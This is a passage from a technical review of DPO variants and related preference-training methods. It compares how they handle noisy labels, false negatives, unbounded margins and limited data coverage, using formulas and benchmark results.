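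Their method, MixDPO, uses DPO for pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, then fine-tunes the model on the chosen responses from the remaining 7,387 pairs. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. The first three columns of figures are win rates in percent, and MT-Bench scores go up to 10.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
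| Before preference training | 3.7 | 10.2 | 3.9 | 4.82 |
| DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 | 5.94 |
| Selective DPO | 8.9 | 30.4 | 20.5 | 5.82 |
| MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 | 6.17 |

MixDPO did much better than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but worse on Arena-Hard, so the improvement is not as consistent as Pang and colleagues claim. The improvement also depends on fine-tuning with only a small share of the pairs. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5, which moved about half the pairs from DPO to fine-tuning, reduced the length-corrected win rate from 14.4% to 3.8%, about the same as before preference training.

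The results for Selective DPO conflict with those its developers reported. In a further test on an instruction-tuned Llama 3, it scored 3.3%, while DPO scored 19.5%. A score that low suggests unsuitable settings, so it is weak evidence against dropping difficult pairs.

Fine-tuning on the chosen response ignores the rejected one. MixDPO's results therefore suggest that pairs with a small gap contain useful chosen responses, but the results give no reason to pick a near-tie as the rejected response. MixDPO also avoids the harm from a false negative in these pairs, because fine-tuning does not train the model to make the rejected response less likely.

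### Discarding pairs with high entropy

Yang and colleagues trained their reward model only on low-entropy pairs, which is the opposite of how methods that mine difficult examples use uncertainty. In a test on 80,000 pairs, the reward model's accuracy fell as the entropy of its prediction rose. They interpret this as a sign of ambiguous labels or extreme difficulty.

Their reward model scored 69.3% on a benchmark before reinforcement learning. Training on all 17,000 pairs raised this to 71.4%, and training on the 2,500 pairs with the lowest entropy raised it to 71.1%. Subsets of the same size with medium and high entropy gave 68.0% and 69.0%, slightly below the score before training. Selecting low-entropy pairs therefore reduced the training data by about 85% but did not improve on the score from using all pairs. They reached the 77.2% mentioned earlier only when they also sorted the selected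 pairs from low to high entropy.

Those last two results are evidence against selecting the most uncertain pairs, at least for reward models. But the entropy measures uncertainty about which response is better, not how uncertain a language model is when it writes either response. The filter can remove ambiguous pairs, but it doesn't use the labels, so it can't directly detect reversed ones. If one response is obviously better but the dataset records it as the worse one, the verdict has low entropy and the filter keeps the pair.

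### Estimating which labels are wrong

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, do use the label. They cite an estimate from 2024 that between 20% and 40% of the pairs in modern preference datasets are wrong or inconsistent. Their method estimates the probability that each label is correct and uses it to weight the pair. Let $p = \sigma(\beta m)$ be the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference, and let $\eta$ be the annotator's estimated reliability. The probability that the label is correct is then

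$$w = \frac{\eta p}{\eta p + (1-\eta)(1-p)}$$

The loss treats the recorded order as correct with weight $w$ and the reverse order as correct with weight $1-w$. During training, the method also updates $\eta$ towards the average $w$ of the annotator's labels. The derivative of the loss with respect to $\beta m$ is $p - w$, compared with $p - 1$ for DPO. With $\eta = 0.9$, the push towards the recorded preference is:

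| $p$ | $w$ | Push in RE-PO | Push in DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.99 |

Cao and colleagues' formulas don't support their claim that the update reverses direction when $w$ is close to zero. If $\eta$ is above 0.5, $w$ is always larger than $p$, and their algorithm recomputes $w$ for every batch. The update from a suspicious pair becomes very small, but it still favours the recorded label. RE-PO therefore mostly ignores reversed labels and learns the right preference from other pairs.

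In a test with artificial label errors, the estimated reliability closely followed the true one. On AlpacaEval 2, adding RE-PO to DPO raised the length-corrected win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral 7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama 3 8B. The Mistral gain was 7.0 points when $\eta$ started at 0.9, but only 2.4 to 2.9 points when it started at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99. On a dataset from 227 human annotators, where the method could estimate each person's reliability separately, the gains were 3.0 and 4.4 points.

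These results suggest that DPO loses some performance by treating every label as equally reliable. But RE-PO can also mistake a useful pair for a mislabelled one. For example, if training on other pairs keeps moving the model towards "Sydney" and away from "Canberra", RE-PO would treat a correct pair that rejects "Sydney" as probably mislabelled. It would then reduce the pair's weight when the pair would be most useful for correcting the model.

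### Margins that grow without limit

Even correct labels can cause overfitting because DPO's loss on a single pair, $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$, keeps falling however large the margin $m$ becomes. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is 0.13 at $m = 20$, 0.007 at $m = 50$ and 0.00005 at $m = 100$. The gradient also shrinks but never reaches zero.

Azar and colleagues used this problem to argue for an alternative loss, identity preference optimization (IPO). If one response always beats another, the Bradley-Terry model can fit this only with an infinite reward gap. The optimal DPO policy then gives the losing response a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$, so the penalty for moving away from the reference policy no longer limits the change.

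This can happen even when people disagree about which response is better, because most pairs appear in a dataset only once. Suppose people prefer the first response to the second 60% of the time. DPO would settle at $\beta m = \log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41, if the pair had many labels. But a single label makes the preference look certain, so the pair's own loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

IPO gives the margin a target. Its loss for one pair, in the form listed by Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, is

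$$\Big(m - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, the target margin is $m = 5$. IPO then trains the model to multiply the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's by $e^5$, or about 148, and penalises any larger margin. This limit also applies to false negatives, so IPO reduces the damage a single wrong label can do.

The experimental evidence for IPO is mixed. Rashidinejad and Tian trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B on its own responses to UltraFeedback prompts and got a length-corrected win rate of 36.6% with IPO and 44.2% with DPO. Cao and colleagues used a very similar setup and got 43.6% with IPO and 40.8% with DPO. The choice of settings may therefore matter as much as the choice of loss.

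Label smoothing is a simpler way to get a finite target. It assumes that a fixed share of labels is wrong. If that share is 10%, the loss is lowest at $\beta m = \log 9$, or about 2.2. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, label smoothing raised DPO's length-corrected win rates by only 1.2 points for Mistral and 0.5 for Llama.

### Small datasets and responses that the data barely cover

Longer training can make a model worse even while its training loss improves. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) found that, with every base model they tried, DPO raised win rates over the first few passes through the data, but win rates then dropped sharply. Stopping at the lowest validation loss did not select the best version of the model.

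Their explanation is that DPO trusts its estimates equally where it has many comparisons and where it has few. For one prompt, they measure how well the data cover a target policy $\pi^*$ by

$$C^* = \sum_y \frac{\pi^*(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{data}}(y)$ is the share of the data's responses that are $y$. Suppose response A makes up 98% of the data, and B and C make up 1% each. A policy that always writes A has a coefficient of 1.02, while one that always writes B has a coefficient of 100. The known guarantees for DPO depend on the largest coefficient of any policy, even if A is the response we want, because one lucky comparison can make B look better than A.

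To avoid this, Barla and colleagues split the data, train a separate model on each part, and combine the models so that a response gets a high probability only if all of them support it. On AlpacaEval 2, their Llama model beat the model it started from in 76.1% of comparisons, versus 69.7% for DPO with an added likelihood term. For Mistral, the figures were 87.2% and 72.4%. Splitting the data into more parts eventually hurt both their 7B models, because each part became too small.

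The same trade-off applies to choosing pairs by uncertainty. If a developer keeps a tenth of the pairs but trains for the same number of steps, the model sees each pair ten times as often, including every false negative the rule selected. A fair comparison between pairs chosen by uncertainty and random pairs should use datasets of equal size and test the model after several amounts of training.

### Good responses rejected by chance

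Rashidinejad and Tian study false negatives that can occur even when the grader is careful. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response whose reward is 1 higher than its alternative's still loses 27% of their comparisons. These losses average out if the response appears in the data a hundred times, but a response that appears only once has a 27% chance of being recorded only as rejected.

They prove that this can damage a model that was already as good as possible. In an example with three responses and rewards between 0 and 1, DPO and IPO both lose more than 0.1 in expected reward with a probability of at least 10%. This can happen with a dataset of any size, as long as the good response remains rare in it. The rewards are bounded, so infinite reward gaps don't cause the loss, and giving the margin a finite target doesn't fully solve the problem.

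The likelihood term, the extra fine-tuning loss on the chosen response, helps when a bad response has been chosen once by chance, because the term more strongly favours good responses that are chosen often. It cannot help a good response that appears only on the rejected side, and the proof also covers DPO with this term.

To protect such responses, Rashidinejad and Tian let the labels change during training. For a pair with one comparison, the label $l$ starts at 1 and moves towards the model's own prediction:

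$$l \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,l + \gamma\,\sigma(d)$$

Here $d$ is the model's current preference for the chosen response over the rejected one, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the label changes. The update from each pair is proportional to $l - \sigma(d)$, so it shrinks as the label $l$ and the prediction $\sigma(d)$ get closer. In the continuous-time version of the method, $d$ can rise by at most $\alpha\hat{\mu}/\gamma$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\hat{\mu}$ is the pair's share of the data. Therefore $d$ stays near its starting value for rare pairs but can move much further for common ones.

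Their full method, POWER-DL, combines these labels with a new loss, POWER. This loss normalises for length, drops the reference policy and includes the likelihood term. The table gives length-corrected win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3 8B models. "Own" means the starting model wrote the responses, and "existing" means they came from the original dataset.

| Data | Before training | DPO | DPO with likelihood term | POWER | POWER-DL |
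|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, existing | 8.0 | 18.5 | 18.3 | 29.6 | 31.5 |
| HelpSteer2, own | 33.4 | 40.9 | 39.9 | 43.5 | 47.2 |
| UltraFeedback, existing | 4.8 | 22.5 | 19.1 | 23.7 | 27.0 |
| UltraFeedback, own | 33.4 | 44.2 | 46.0 | 46.9 | 49.0 |

The likelihood term alone helped in only one of the four settings. Labels that change during training added 2.0 to 3.6 points to POWER, which is some evidence that they are useful. But the theory does not fully explain this gain. Almost every pair in these datasets appears once, so $\hat{\mu}$ is nearly the same for all of them. Any extra protection for rare responses must come from how the network generalises between similar responses, which the theorem does not model.

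### Limiting the weight of uncertain pairs

A developer can also keep the labels fixed and limit how much any one pair affects training. Suppose the raw weights in a batch of four pairs are 1, 1, 1 and 9, so the last pair has 75% of the total weight. Dividing every weight by the batch average keeps the overall step size steady but doesn't change that share. Clipping the raw weights at 3 reduces it to 50%.

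*TUR-DPO* and the verifier-guided study of 1.5B models both limit the weight given to each pair, but their main results don't isolate the effect of those limits. Limits can stop one bad pair from dominating a batch, but if a quarter of the selected pairs have wrong labels, about a quarter of the data will still be mislabelled.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, learn a limited scale for each prompt. In their main version, the quantity $\beta m$ inside DPO's logistic function becomes

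$$\frac{\beta m - \tau k}{q(x)}$$

where $k$ is the strength of preference that the annotators recorded, and $\tau$ sets how much that strength counts. The scale $q(x)$ always lies between 1/2 and 2, and its geometric mean over the training prompts is 1. To fit it, they train five auxiliary models and apply each to prompts it has not seen. If the margins on those prompts tend to fall short of $\tau k$, $q$ tends to rise, which makes the loss less sensitive to the shortfall.

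The best version learns the scale $q$ and also normalises for length. With Llama 3.1 8B, its responses beat those of DPO in 68.0% of comparisons on 400 prompts and 65.3% on another 800. With $q$ fixed at 1, the figures were 62.0% and 56.6%, so learning the scale seems to help. But without length normalisation, it added only about one percentage point on each set of prompts. All of these models used a single training seed.

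Khorasani and colleagues warn that $q$ may not measure label noise. They prove that two prompts can have different scales just because response lengths vary more for one than for the other, although length normalisation removes this effect in their example. Because the scale is set per prompt, it also cannot identify which of several candidates is a false negative.

### Training on reliable failures alone

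Some checks make false negatives almost impossible. If a program fails a valid test, it is wrong, but a program that passes every available test may still contain a bug. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured both kinds of error for samples from 4B and 8B Qwen 3 models:

| Check | Failures that were truly wrong | Passes that were wrong |
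|---|---|---|
| Public tests on three coding benchmarks | 100% | 20% to 67% |
| Constraints in logic puzzles | 100% | 73% to 78% |
| The model's own check of mathematics solutions | 96% to 97% | 44% to 46% |

Even the least reliable of these checks would limit the damage from selection. If 4.2% of the responses it marks as wrong are actually correct, and the selection rule is three times as likely to pick a correct response as an incorrect one, correct responses make up about 12% of the picks. With valid tests, that share stays at zero however strongly the rule favours confident responses.

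In DPO, the problem then affects the chosen responses, because a developer who takes them from the passes will often choose a wrong one. NOPO, from Xu and colleagues, avoids this by training only on failures. It lowers the probability of each failed response, and this effect fades once the probability is well below its value under the reference policy. NOPO also multiplies the effect by the share of responses to the same prompt that passed, so the model does not train on a prompt where none passed. Without this weight, lowering the probability of every response could move the model from one kind of failure to another.

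The comparison methods include GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that rewards passes and penalises failures. The figures are the average share of problems, in percent, for which at least one of 16 samples was correct:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 46.9 | 48.9 | 52.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 44.9 | 48.3 | 52.1 |

NOPO did better than GRPO in nine of the ten combinations of model and benchmark. This is good evidence that trustworthy rejected labels can be enough to improve a model. But the measure was success in at least one of 16 attempts, which rewards variety, so the gains may not carry over to a user who asks for only one answer. NOPO also trains on all the failures it samples, so the results don't show whether confident failures are more useful than others.

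In the earlier experiment with eight wrong programs per prompt, from *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, every rejected program had failed at least one test. False negatives are therefore unlikely to explain why rejecting the less likely programs worked slightly better. They could still explain a similar result where labels come from a reward model or a general-purpose judge.
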